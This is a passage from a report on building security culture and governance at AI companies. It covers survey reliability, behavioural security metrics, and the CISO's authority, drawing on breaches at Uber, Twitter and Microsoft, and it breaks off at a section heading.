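Researchers usually judge a group of questions by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer questions that are supposedly about the same thing. If there are k questions and the average correlation between any two of them is r, the standardized form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an average correlation of 0.3 between questions, a three-question scale has a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of reliability) of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and a ten-question scale has 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. Longer scales are more reliable because the random errors in people's answers partly cancel out. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

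Bach and Kaiser's survey fell short of that on every dimension. In the summer of 2025, they invited all 21,148 employees and contractors of a large global organization, and 6,502 responded. The survey had 35 statements in nine dimensions, and the alphas ranged from 0.23 to 0.67. Bach and Kaiser attribute the low alphas to how short the survey was. Most dimensions had only three or four statements because the organization didn't want to take people away from paid work for long.

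We can check this explanation by rearranging the formula to find the average correlation between questions implied by each alpha, and then the number of similar questions needed for an alpha of 0.7. The results are approximate because the calculation assumes the reported alphas are standardized.

| Dimension in Bach and Kaiser | Statements | Reported alpha | Implied average correlation | Statements needed for 0.7 |
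|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (policies and access) | 6 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 7 |
| Email use | 6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 21 |
| Social media use | 3 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 24 |

The small number of statements explains the results for governance and incident reporting pretty well, since a few more would have been enough. It doesn't explain the result for email, which had as many statements as governance. For email, the more likely cause is the statements themselves. One is that links in emails help people get things done faster, which even a very careful person could agree with. Another is that the employee is sometimes unsure whether a link is safe, which could be a sign of ignorance or of healthy caution.

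A low alpha also makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose that people's attitudes to email had a true correlation of 0.5 with how they handle real messages. A scale with a reliability of 0.41 would show a correlation of only about 0.5 × √0.41, or 0.32, even if the company measured the behavior perfectly.

A high alpha can be misleading too. The full HAIS-Q has an alpha of 0.96, but with 63 statements, an average correlation of only about 0.28 between them is enough to produce it. That is barely higher than the average for the governance statements. Alpha will also be high if some people consistently flatter themselves while others are consistently modest, even though the scale is then partly measuring modesty.

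In Bach and Kaiser's results, the median score for password management was 5 out of 5. At least half of the respondents had no room to improve, so a later survey could miss real progress. Line managers also outscored other staff on seven of the nine dimensions. Bach and Kaiser think this may be because managers there are responsible for their teams' security behavior. That is plausible, but managers with that responsibility also have more reason to give the expected answers.

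### Measures of what people do

Microsoft has reported a nine-point rise in its engineers' security sentiment, but that is only evidence of what people say, and a company also has records of what they do. Nuclear Transport Solutions, a British company that tried NPSA's tool, runs surveys and also tracks reports of close calls and security events. Many companies count how many staff click on fake phishing emails, although the result depends heavily on how convincing the email is. Four other measures are probably more useful to an AI company, but staff or managers can game all of them.

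**Unused access** is the share of all access permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. A high share suggests that people keep access in case they need it, which is normal at an open startup and is what least privilege is meant to end. Engineers can game the measure with a script that opens every system once a month. The security team can game it more easily by merging 50 narrow permissions into one broad role that an engineer uses daily. The unused share then drops to zero, but the engineer can still reach all 50 systems. The company would therefore do better to count the underlying permissions, and to report those for model weights separately. It can leave out access that should rarely be used, such as an emergency login.

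**Time to report a lost laptop.** This is the time between the owner noticing the loss and the security team hearing about it. It is a good test of whether people feel safe admitting a mistake, because someone who fears punishment may spend the weekend looking for the laptop before reporting it. That person can also claim to have noticed the loss on Monday morning, so the security team should check when the laptop last connected to the company's network. Laptops that nobody reports won't appear in the figures, and the company has to find those by checking its inventory. A company that loses 20 laptops a year has too few reports in a month to learn much from a monthly average.

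**Exceptions granted.** An exception is permission to ignore a security rule, usually for a limited time. A high number of exceptions may mean that managers give in too easily or that the rule doesn't fit the work. A low number is also ambiguous, because staff may have stopped asking and found a workaround. Managers can lower the number by refusing every request, granting one exception to a whole department, or calling an exception a pilot. The company should also record how many people each exception covers, how long staff wait for an answer, and how many exceptions are still in use after they expire. If requests fall while waiting times grow, staff have probably given up on the process.

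**Red-team tests.** A red team attacks the company, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. How staff respond matters most for measuring culture. A tester might follow someone through a locked door, or ask in a chat channel for a document that the tester's project doesn't require. The company records how many people refuse, how many report the attempt, and how quickly. These tests come closest to measuring Schein's unspoken assumptions, because people have little time to work out the approved answer. Managers can game the tests by warning their teams, keeping the weakest offices out of scope, or fixing only the route that the last test used. Someone outside the tested department should choose the targets and dates.

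People are much more likely to game a measure once it affects bonuses or promotions. During the first few months, a company would do better to use these numbers only to find problems, because it will need accurate figures to compare with later.

### A baseline for a company of 1,500

A low response rate makes a company-wide survey hard to interpret. If 31% of staff answer, as in Bach and Kaiser's study, the company gets responses from 465 of its 1,500 people. Suppose 80% of them say they would question a stranger in a restricted room. The other 1,035 might all say the same, or none of them might, so the true share for the whole company could be anywhere from 25% to 94%. Bach and Kaiser found only tiny differences between early and late responders, which is a little reassuring but isn't direct evidence about people who never responded.

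A random sample of 200 employees would be more informative if the company followed up until 180 people answered. If the result were again 80%, the share among all 200 would be between 72% and 82%, depending on the 20 who didn't answer, with a sampling margin of about six points. Orehek and Petrič recommend inviting all employees, partly because this can reveal differences between departments. That is sensible for a later survey, when the company has decided which differences it cares about, but for a first baseline, a reliable figure for the whole company is more important than a weak one for every team.

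In the first week, the security chief and other leaders would choose about five habits that matter most for protecting the company's weights, algorithmic secrets and customer data. They could use NPSA's workshop to do this. Meanwhile, the security team would count permissions unused for 90 days, starting with the systems that hold weights, and collect a year of records on lost laptops and exceptions. Most of this data already exists, though at a fast-growing company some of it will be messy.

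In the second week, the company would send a survey of about 25 questions to the random sample, and separately to a sample of contractors, since a contractor's login was the way into Mythos Preview. The questions should ask about specific actions in the past month, with several on each habit so that the answers are reasonably reliable. One good general statement from the scales that Orehek and Petrič reviewed is that colleagues would warn the employee if they saw the employee taking risks, because people find it easier to be honest about colleagues than about themselves. Staff should find the survey on the company's internal site, as employees did in Bach and Kaiser's study, because security courses teach people to distrust unexpected emails with links.

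During the third week, someone from outside the security team would interview about 20 people from different teams and ask what they do when a rule gets in their way. At Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site that also tried NPSA's tool, staff found the difficult comments the most useful. A red team would also approach 40 randomly chosen people with an improper request for a restricted document. If ten hand it over, the share of the whole company that would do so is probably between 13% and 41%. That is enough to show a problem, though the range is too wide to detect a modest improvement later. The red team shouldn't tell managers who handed over the document, or people won't report the next test honestly.

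The company should compare the results in the last week. If 90% of staff say they never share restricted documents but a quarter give one to the red team, the company should trust the test over the survey and use the interviews to find out why. It should then tell staff the overall results and what it plans to change, but share the details of each team's weaknesses only with a small group. As the rules tighten, it can check the access and exception figures monthly and repeat the survey and red-team test after about six months, with the same core questions and a new random sample.

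## Giving the security chief authority: failures at Uber and Twitter

A company that has measured its security culture needs someone with the power to act on the results. Uber and Twitter both grew from startups into companies that held data on millions of people, and both had security failures that involved senior executives. Prosecutors and regulators investigated, so the record is unusually detailed, though some parts are better established than others. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled its cases against both companies, so no court tested most of its allegations.

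### How Uber lost the same kind of key twice

Uber stored rider and driver data on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs logged in to read this data with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The easiest way to give a program its key is to write it into the code. An Uber engineer publicly posted one of these keys on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In 2014, a hacker used the key to download drivers' names and license numbers. WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Reissuing Expanded Data Security Settlement with Uber* (2018) puts the number of drivers at about 110,000. Uber told half of them about the breach in early 2015 and the other half in mid-2016.

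In November 2014, the press reported on "God View", an internal Uber tracking tool that displayed riders' personal information. Uber replied that it had a strict policy on who could look at this data, and that data security specialists monitored and audited access on an ongoing basis. The FTC later alleged that they didn't. It said that between about August 2015 and May 2016, Uber was slow to follow up automated alerts about possible misuse, and that for roughly the first six months it monitored only access to the accounts of high-profile insiders, such as its own executives. If so, the gap in monitoring least affected the executives who could have fixed it.

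The FTC opened an investigation soon after the 2014 breach became public. In 2015, Uber hired Joseph Sullivan as chief security officer, a job that includes the CISO's duties. He had worked on computer hacking cases as a federal prosecutor. Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security program and testified about its use of encryption, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in his case, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025).

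Hackers got in again in the autumn of 2016, in much the same way. Uber's engineers reached its private code through their own GitHub accounts, which they had generally registered with personal email addresses. The FTC says Uber neither banned reused passwords nor required a second login step, and the intruders said they had used passwords exposed in other companies' breaches. In the code, they found another AWS key. Within a month, they had downloaded 25.6 million names with email addresses, 22.1 million names with mobile numbers and 607,000 names with license numbers, all of people in the US. *Did a former Uber executive's conviction just make the CISO job harder?* (Carpenter, 2022) gives the usual total of 57 million accounts, which includes people in other countries.

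The second key was at least in private code, but a weak password on any engineer's account with access could expose that code. The practice of writing keys into code had continued despite a breach, a federal investigation and the arrival of a well-known security chief. The court's account doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that removing every key from a large codebase takes engineers weeks and doesn't give them anything to launch.

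### The $100,000 payment

On November 14, 2016, one of the attackers contacted Uber. By the next day, Sullivan knew that someone had broken into the company's accounts and might have taken data. He and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressured them to sign a nondisclosure agreement that described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewarded outside researchers for finding and reporting flaws. The agreement did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. They first signed the agreement with pseudonyms, then again with their real names after Uber had investigated further.

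Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, though he told other employees he had. Nobody told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber's private data on AWS was encrypted, although the breach had just exposed unencrypted files. According to the Ninth Circuit, he and his team knew that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions".

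In autumn 2017, Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing, and left out how large the breach was and how much Uber had paid. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public that November, a year after Uber had learned of it. The FTC withdrew its settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting duties.

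### The conviction and what it means for other security chiefs

In October 2022, a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). The Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case that November. MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reported in June that the Supreme Court had also refused to take the case. The refusal ended the direct appeal, but it doesn't mean that the justices agree with the Ninth Circuit's decision.

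Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, leaving no felony to conceal. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* reports that they claimed an Uber lawyer had testified that a bounty payment makes access authorized. The judges replied that access is either authorized or not when it happens. They noted that if permission could change afterward, a company could withdraw it from honest researchers who had already run their tests. They left open whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance. An AI company that invites outsiders to attack its systems should therefore put the limits in writing before they start, particularly after Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral over whether the program's rules had been broken.

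On the obstruction charge, Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges decided they didn't need to settle this, because neither side disputed that Uber had such a duty, and it is a crime to deliberately cause someone else to breach a duty like that. The judges also quickly dismissed his argument that he had told Kalanick. So a security chief can't assume that informing the chief executive is enough.

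The day after the verdict, Carpenter said there was no simple answer to whether it had made the CISO's job harder. Sullivan was convicted of concealing a breach from an agency that was already investigating the company's security. Being breached is not itself an offense, but security chiefs are often the first to know the facts, so they are also the most exposed if a company decides to stay quiet.

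Uber had another intrusion in September 2022, a few weeks before the verdict. The attacker had a contractor's password and sent repeated login prompts until the contractor approved one. The second login step that Uber hadn't required on GitHub in 2016 was no longer enough, because a tired person may approve a prompt just to stop the notifications. Hardware security keys remove this weakness. A security chief also needs the authority to impose the same login rules on contractors as on employees.

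### Twitter under a federal order

Twitter's security trouble began with broad employee access. The FTC alleged that from July 2006 to July 2009, nearly all of Twitter's employees had administrative control of the system, including access to users' private information (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010). This probably felt normal in a company of a few dozen people. Between January and May 2009, hackers gained administrative control twice. In 2011, the FTC finalized a settlement that required Twitter to set up a comprehensive security program and have an independent auditor assess it every other year for ten years. The settlement also barred Twitter from misleading consumers about its security for twenty years.

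The order did not stop a foreign government from getting user information through an employee. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa for Twitter from 2013 to 2015. According to the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), he gave a high-level Saudi official confidential information about two Saudi dissidents who used Twitter, and the official wired him $300,000. Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, who had left for Saudi Arabia by then. A job in media partnerships does not seem to require confidential details about dissidents.

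A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed one of the convictions, for falsifying a document, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. He had made a fake invoice at home in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs, and the justices held that prosecutors should have tried him for it in Seattle, not San Francisco. The ruling left in place his convictions for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and for fraud, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Abouammo had already left prison in June 2025. The reversal was about where the trial took place, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that a state paid a Twitter employee for users' information.

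On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency firms. They had phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from its IT department and sent them to a fake login page. When an employee typed in a password, the hackers entered it on the real site. The site then sent the employee a second login request, which some employees approved. Four employees gave up their credentials. The hackers then posted messages from the stolen accounts promising to double any bitcoin people sent, and took more than $118,000.

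New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of those cryptocurrency firms, investigated and found that Twitter lacked adequate access controls and security monitoring and had no CISO at the time, according to the summary in Cooley (2020), *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*. Some of the employees who got the calls had reported them, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. A security chief might have warned the other employees or locked the account tools for a few hours, but without one, it was less clear who could make such a decision. ITPro reports that Twitter responded with extra security training, which would help employees handle similar calls but does less to limit how many people can change an account.

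The risk from an attack like this depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose one employee in 20 would fall for a convincing call. If 50 people can use the account tools and the attacker calls them all, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. With ten people, it is 40%. Training that halved the one-in-20 rate would lower the chance for 50 people only to 72%, so cutting access to ten people would reduce the risk more.

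The outside audits continued during these years. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* covers the two years to September 12, 2019, ten months before the takeovers, and examines a statement by Twitter's management that the company had a comprehensive security program. Such an audit reviews the previous two years, and the auditors can't lock a tool during an attack.

In 2022 Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had run Twitter's security until the company fired him that January, filed a complaint with US authorities. He accused executives of misleading the board and regulators about serious weaknesses, and said that far too many employees could reach sensitive systems. Twitter called the complaint inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance. Zatko had reason to resent the company, but his claim about broad access fits what the FTC alleged about Twitter's early years and what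 New York's investigators found in 2020. His claim that executives misled the board is harder to check from outside.

### What the failures have in common

At both companies, people had access that their work didn't require, and nobody had an immediate interest in taking it away. An engineer who loses access complains the same day, but nobody sees the breach that the company avoids. The keys in Uber's code were a similar problem, because a key keeps working after the engineer who put it there changes teams, and it gives the same access to anyone who finds it. A security chief can solve both problems by making permissions and keys expire unless someone renews them, but only with the authority to enforce this despite complaints.

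Twitter had no security chief in 2020, so it is fair to conclude that it needed a strong one. That explanation fits Uber less well. Sullivan, its security chief, could reach the chief executive, and from August 2016 he was also deputy general counsel, so he had more standing than most people in his job, and the court's opinion doesn't describe him trying to stop a launch and failing. He used his authority to control what other people learned about the breach, and the account became milder as it was passed on. The agreement described the theft as research, and a year later Khosrowshahi heard that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

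An AI company therefore has to give its CISO the power to stop dangerous work and make sure that no single person, including the CISO, can hide a breach from the people who need to know.

### Whom the CISO reports to

At many startups, the first security hire is an engineer who reports to the head of engineering, and that reporting line stays in place by default. It helps the CISO hear about new systems early and get fixes built. But the head of engineering, who also has to ship on time, then decides whether a security problem justifies a delay and whether anyone more senior hears about it.

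Each additional manager between the CISO and the board may soften a warning before passing it on. If, for example, each manager passes on a serious warning at full strength 80% of the time, the board has about a 51% chance of hearing it at full strength after three managers. Speaking to the board directly avoids this risk, although the CISO may soften the warning too.

Having the CISO report to the general counsel has some appeal because lawyers know when the law requires a company to disclose a problem. But they are less able to judge whether an engineering fix is good enough, and they may prefer to put as little as possible in writing. A CISO who reports only to the board would be independent of management, but boards meet a few times a year and can't settle a dispute about a training run scheduled for that night.

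The CISO should probably report to the chief executive and also meet a board committee every quarter without the chief executive present. The CISO should be able to call the committee's chair at any time, and the chief executive should need the committee's approval to fire the CISO. Reporting to the chief executive isn't enough by itself, since Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment. The company should also name a deputy who takes over the CISO's powers the day the post becomes vacant.

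The main objection is that a chief executive who feels watched may tell the CISO less. A CISO who calls the board over every dispute will also quickly lose its attention. Directors who represent investors may want speed as much as the executives do, so at least one director should understand security well enough to ask hard questions. Two scandals can't prove that this reporting line works better than the others, since courts and regulators rarely write about companies that avoided a breach.

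### What the CISO may block

Suppose a product has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and fixing it would delay the launch by three days at a cost of $1 million a day. The expected loss is $5 million and the delay costs $3 million, so the company should wait. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2.5 million and the company should launch. A CISO who gets blamed for breaches but not for delays will want to block the launch in both cases, while a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date will want to go ahead in both. Because nobody knows the probability very accurately, each can argue for an estimate that suits them.

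A general veto leaves this decision to someone with a reason to say no. It can also turn other teams against security. Teams that expect a refusal show their plans to security as late as possible, describe them in bland terms or split a risky change into several harmless-looking ones. The CISO then has more formal power but knows less about what the company is doing. This would be especially damaging in a research company, where the CISO depends on researchers to explain which of their ideas are valuable and who is working on them.

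However, a CISO who can only advise will lose most arguments in the last week before a launch, and staff will notice. A sensible compromise is to give the CISO strong powers over a short list of actions and let the chief executive overrule the CISO on most of them, but only in writing and with a copy to the board committee.

| Decision | What the CISO may do | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a suspicious login or leaked key | Act at once and explain afterwards | Chief executive, after hearing the reason |
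| Copying model weights to a new system | Refuse until the system passes a review | Chief executive, in writing to the board committee |
| Connecting an outside tool to internal chat | Refuse for channels that discuss secret methods | Chief executive, in writing to the board committee |
| Launching a product with a serious known flaw | Delay the launch for up to 72 hours | Chief executive, in writing to the board committee |
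| Choosing which research to pursue | Advise | Nobody needs to |

The CISO should have the most power where wrongly blocking something is easy to undo or wrongly allowing it is impossible to undo. If the security team cuts off a contractor by mistake, the contractor loses an afternoon of work, whereas the group that got into Mythos Preview with a contractor's credentials used it for two weeks. The CISO also needs strong power over copying model weights, because a company can't recall a stolen copy. Delaying a launch is more disruptive and the risk is often disputed, so the CISO can hold one for only three days, which is enough time to fix a simple flaw or get the chief executive to look at a difficult one.

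To keep this power from damaging working relationships, the CISO should have to answer requests by a deadline and explain with every refusal what would change the answer. The board committee should review the overrides each quarter. A year without any may mean that the CISO is choosing refusals very well, or is too timid to block anything the chief executive wants. Many overrides mean that either the list is badly drawn or the chief executive isn't taking it seriously.

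A chief executive determined to launch can still sign the form, so some people in security would say that even this is too weak. But signing for a specific risk is uncomfortable, and it leaves a record that investigators can read later. Much of the harm from a theft of model weights could fall on people outside the company, so there is a good case for requiring the board committee to agree before anyone overrules the CISO on model weights.

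### Who decides on disclosure

Sullivan was poorly placed to decide whether Uber should tell the FTC about the second breach. He had just testified about the company's security, so disclosure would have made his testimony look wrong. Most CISOs have a milder form of this conflict, because a breach usually reflects on their work. But they also understand the facts best, and a company that excludes its CISO may accidentally tell regulators something untrue.

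The chief executive has a conflict too, particularly during a fundraising round. The general counsel is better placed to decide what the law requires, but depends on others to learn what happened. A company can therefore divide the job, with investigators writing a short factual summary of what the intruders reached, how many people it affects, whether the data was encrypted, and what the company has told regulators on the subject. They send it to the CISO, the general counsel, the chief executive and the chair of the board committee at the same time, so that nobody can soften it before the others see it. The general counsel then decides whether the law requires disclosure. If the general counsel decides that it does, the chief executive can't overrule the decision. If the facts contradict an earlier statement to a regulator, an outside lawyer reviews the general counsel's decision.

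At Uber, this would have brought the breach to the general counsel's attention within days. Sullivan could still have pressed the investigators to write a misleading summary, which is a reason to let investigators contact the committee's chair directly.

Involving more people makes a leak more likely, and early accounts of a breach are often wrong. Announcing a flaw before engineers have fixed it invites other attackers, and the police may ask for silence, as they might have with the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. These are good reasons to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the board. After the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public. Whether the public should have heard sooner is debatable, but the directors at least had a chance to object.

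AI companies also have to plan for thefts that disclosure laws may not cover. Breach notification laws are mostly about personal data, and a stolen training method contains none. A general counsel who considers only what the law requires may conclude that the company doesn't have to tell anyone a foreign state has stolen its best ideas. The board should decide in advance which thefts of weights or algorithmic secrets the company will report to the government even when the law doesn't require it, and how quickly, because executives will find it much harder to agree in the week after a breach.

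A CISO considering a job at such a company has good reason to ask for all of this in writing, and for access to a personal lawyer paid for by the company. After Sullivan's case, having told the chief executive is a poor defense, and having emailed a dated summary to the board chair is a much better one.

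## Getting leaders to put security first: Microsoft and the AI companies

Even a CISO with the authority to refuse a risky launch depends on a chief executive who rarely overrules them. Leaders also make many decisions that the CISO never sees, such as which project gets more engineers and who gets promoted. Microsoft's leaders have tried twice, about twenty years apart, to put security first in such decisions. A government panel investigated what went wrong in between, which makes Microsoft the best-documented example, though it is far larger and older than any AI startup. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic made some costly decisions in 2026, but not all were about security.

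### Gates's memo and the halt to Windows development

In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's server software and embarrassed the company. That December, the security engineer Michael Howard spent two hours explaining software flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief software architect, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it, as Howard recalled in an anniversary post for Microsoft (2022). On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all full-time staff a memo on "trustworthy computing". When they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

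Outsiders had reason to doubt the initiative, which was Microsoft's third on security in a year, according to Cherry (2002) in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*. Cherry still thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top. Gates's memo praised a change to the email program Outlook that blocked viruses. The Register replied that Microsoft had made this simple fix only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by results, but warned that progress toward trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress through a list of features.

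Microsoft then told 7,000 programmers to stop development in February 2002 for special security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. If the pause lasted only that month, it took up about 580 years of work. The Windows team also searched its existing code for flaws, which took longer than planned. A month in which nobody builds features and no manager gets in trouble for it is harder for engineers to ignore than a memo. Gates also made the chief technology officer, Craig Mundie, answerable to him if the company didn't follow through, according to eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002).

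After a halt like this, people go back to their old deadlines. Microsoft's more lasting change was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that became compulsory for most of its products in 2004, so that security checks no longer depended on Gates's attention. While designing a product, a team works out how someone might attack it. The team also runs tools that look for common coding mistakes, and the product has to pass a final security review before release. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* describes the process as the most visible response to the memo.

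In 2014, Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved much of the work into its cloud and legal divisions. This could mean that the group had succeeded, since security arguably belongs in the teams that build products, or that leaders were starting to lose interest. The bigger problem was that Microsoft's business had changed. Its Security Development Lifecycle was mostly designed to catch flaws in software before customers bought it. By the 2020s, Microsoft was also running a cloud service that held its customers' email, and keeping that service safe depended on routine work such as replacing old keys.

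### How one old key opened 500 people's email

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the login system issues a token, a small file that proves who the person is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and its email servers check the signature. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token for any account it covers, without a password.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 used such a key to read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts. The panel judged that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government and was spying.

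Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. Microsoft hadn't finished an automatic replacement system and had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

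The decision to stop replacing keys probably looked sensible when Microsoft made it. Customers complain about an outage within minutes, whereas nobody outside the company notices an old key. A company can make this choice simply because a senior person asks about outages every week and never about keys, even if nobody has decided that security doesn't matter.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and gave seven grounds:

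- Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion.
- It did not discover the theft of its key by itself, but relied on a customer to notice something odd.
- Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
- In 2021, Microsoft let an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company join its network without detecting that hackers had compromised it.
- It was slow to correct false public statements about how it had lost the key.
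- In a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, another state's hackers reached sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems.
- Essential services depend so heavily on Microsoft's products that it needs to meet the highest standards.

Essential services depend on Microsoft, so it needs a good security culture, but that dependence doesn't show that its culture is bad. Any large company that a skilled state has broken into will also look careless once investigators list its mistakes. Comparing Microsoft with other cloud companies partly answers this second objection. All of its major competitors had redesigned their systems to deal with stolen keys, including Google, which did so after hackers broke into it in 2009, so Microsoft could have known what to do.

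Microsoft's delay in correcting its false statement is the best evidence about its leadership, because the correction required no difficult engineering. In September 2023, Microsoft published a post saying that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon found that it had no evidence of the key in any such file. It admitted to the review board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft described the errors as "not material". Before the correction, customers were deciding how far to trust its cloud on the assumption that Microsoft knew what had gone wrong.

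The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a security plan with specific dates and hold leaders at every level accountable for it. It also said they should consider having teams give feature development lower priority until security had improved substantially. Gates made a similar request in a 2002 memo, which the board quoted, concluding that Microsoft had drifted away from it.

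### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had already announced its second attempt, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Robert Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out neglected old technology (Joyce (2024), *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The company expanded the initiative in May 2024, a month after the board's report, and this time it changed what its leaders were paid for.

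Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would decide one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. This affects total pay less than it might seem to. If individual performance decides half of a bonus, for example, security decides a sixth, and top executives get most of their pay in stock. For the year to June 2024, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the directors to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and they cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, which was roughly 6% less than he would otherwise have received. The publicity may have mattered more than the money, since everyone at Microsoft could read about the cut.

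In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review. Employees agree with their managers on what they will do for security and later discuss whether they did it. An engineer who spends a month removing old permissions can now cite that work when seeking a promotion. But many people will just write a paragraph about having finished their training. The policy could also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes if they expect that to lower their rating. A company that copies this should count prompt reporting in a person's favor and judge managers on things they control, such as how much expired access their teams still have, rather than on whether an incident happened.

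Microsoft also appointed deputy CISOs for its engineering divisions and main security functions. They sit on a governance council led by the CISO, so each division has a named person who has to know its risks and report them outside the division. By late 2025, Microsoft had added three more areas, including suppliers and other third parties, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Covering third parties seems sensible, since Cathedral later got into Anthropic through third-party business software. The deputies record risks in one central register, which makes it harder for two divisions to assume that the other is fixing a shared problem.

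Microsoft's senior leadership team reviews the initiative weekly and reports to the board every quarter. A weekly review is a fairly good way to address problems like the one with the 2016 key, provided that someone puts routine maintenance on the agenda. In September 2024, Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative, or about 15% of the 228,000 people it employed that summer. The count depends on what Microsoft considers security work, and might include an engineer who replaces an old login system during an already planned upgrade.

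### What the progress figures measure

Microsoft produced all the figures on the initiative's progress and chose which ones to publish. Some measure activity, such as completion of training. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that 95% of employees had completed a course on AI-powered attacks. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put completion of a different compulsory course at more than 99% of full-time employees. Because training is compulsory, these numbers mostly reflect how well Microsoft reminds employees to finish it. Studies of compulsory courses generally find weak effects on behavior.

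By July 2026, phishing-resistant authentication covered 99.97% of pairs of users and devices at Microsoft. This is much better evidence than a training record, because a fake login page gets nothing reusable from those users even if they have forgotten the whole course. The remaining 0.03% still matters because attackers look for unprotected pairs, and if Microsoft had 400,000 pairs, 120 would be unprotected. In late 2023, Russian hackers got into Microsoft's systems by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login step. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in January 2024.

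Stronger logins wouldn't have stopped Storm-0558, however, because a group that can forge tokens doesn't need to log in. Microsoft reported a change relevant to that intrusion in September 2024, when it said it now kept the keys for its main login systems in special hardware and replaced them automatically. A company reporting its progress should connect each figure to an attack that the change being measured would have prevented.

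Microsoft's other numbers for July 2026 are harder to interpret. It had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources and removed 1.4 million unused apps. These counts partly reflect how much had piled up, and without the totals we can't tell how much remains. Microsoft also said that its default settings stopped 83% of the automated systems that build its software from fetching components from unapproved places. This figure is more useful because it shows that 17% of those systems remain.

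In November 2025, Microsoft listed five of the initiative's 28 objectives as nearly complete, twelve as having made significant progress and eleven as further behind. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If there are still 28, ten remain in the slowest group, only one fewer than eight months earlier, despite Microsoft's enormous security budget. A startup has far less old technology to replace, but its leaders should still expect the work to take years.

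### The SharePoint attacks and other criticism

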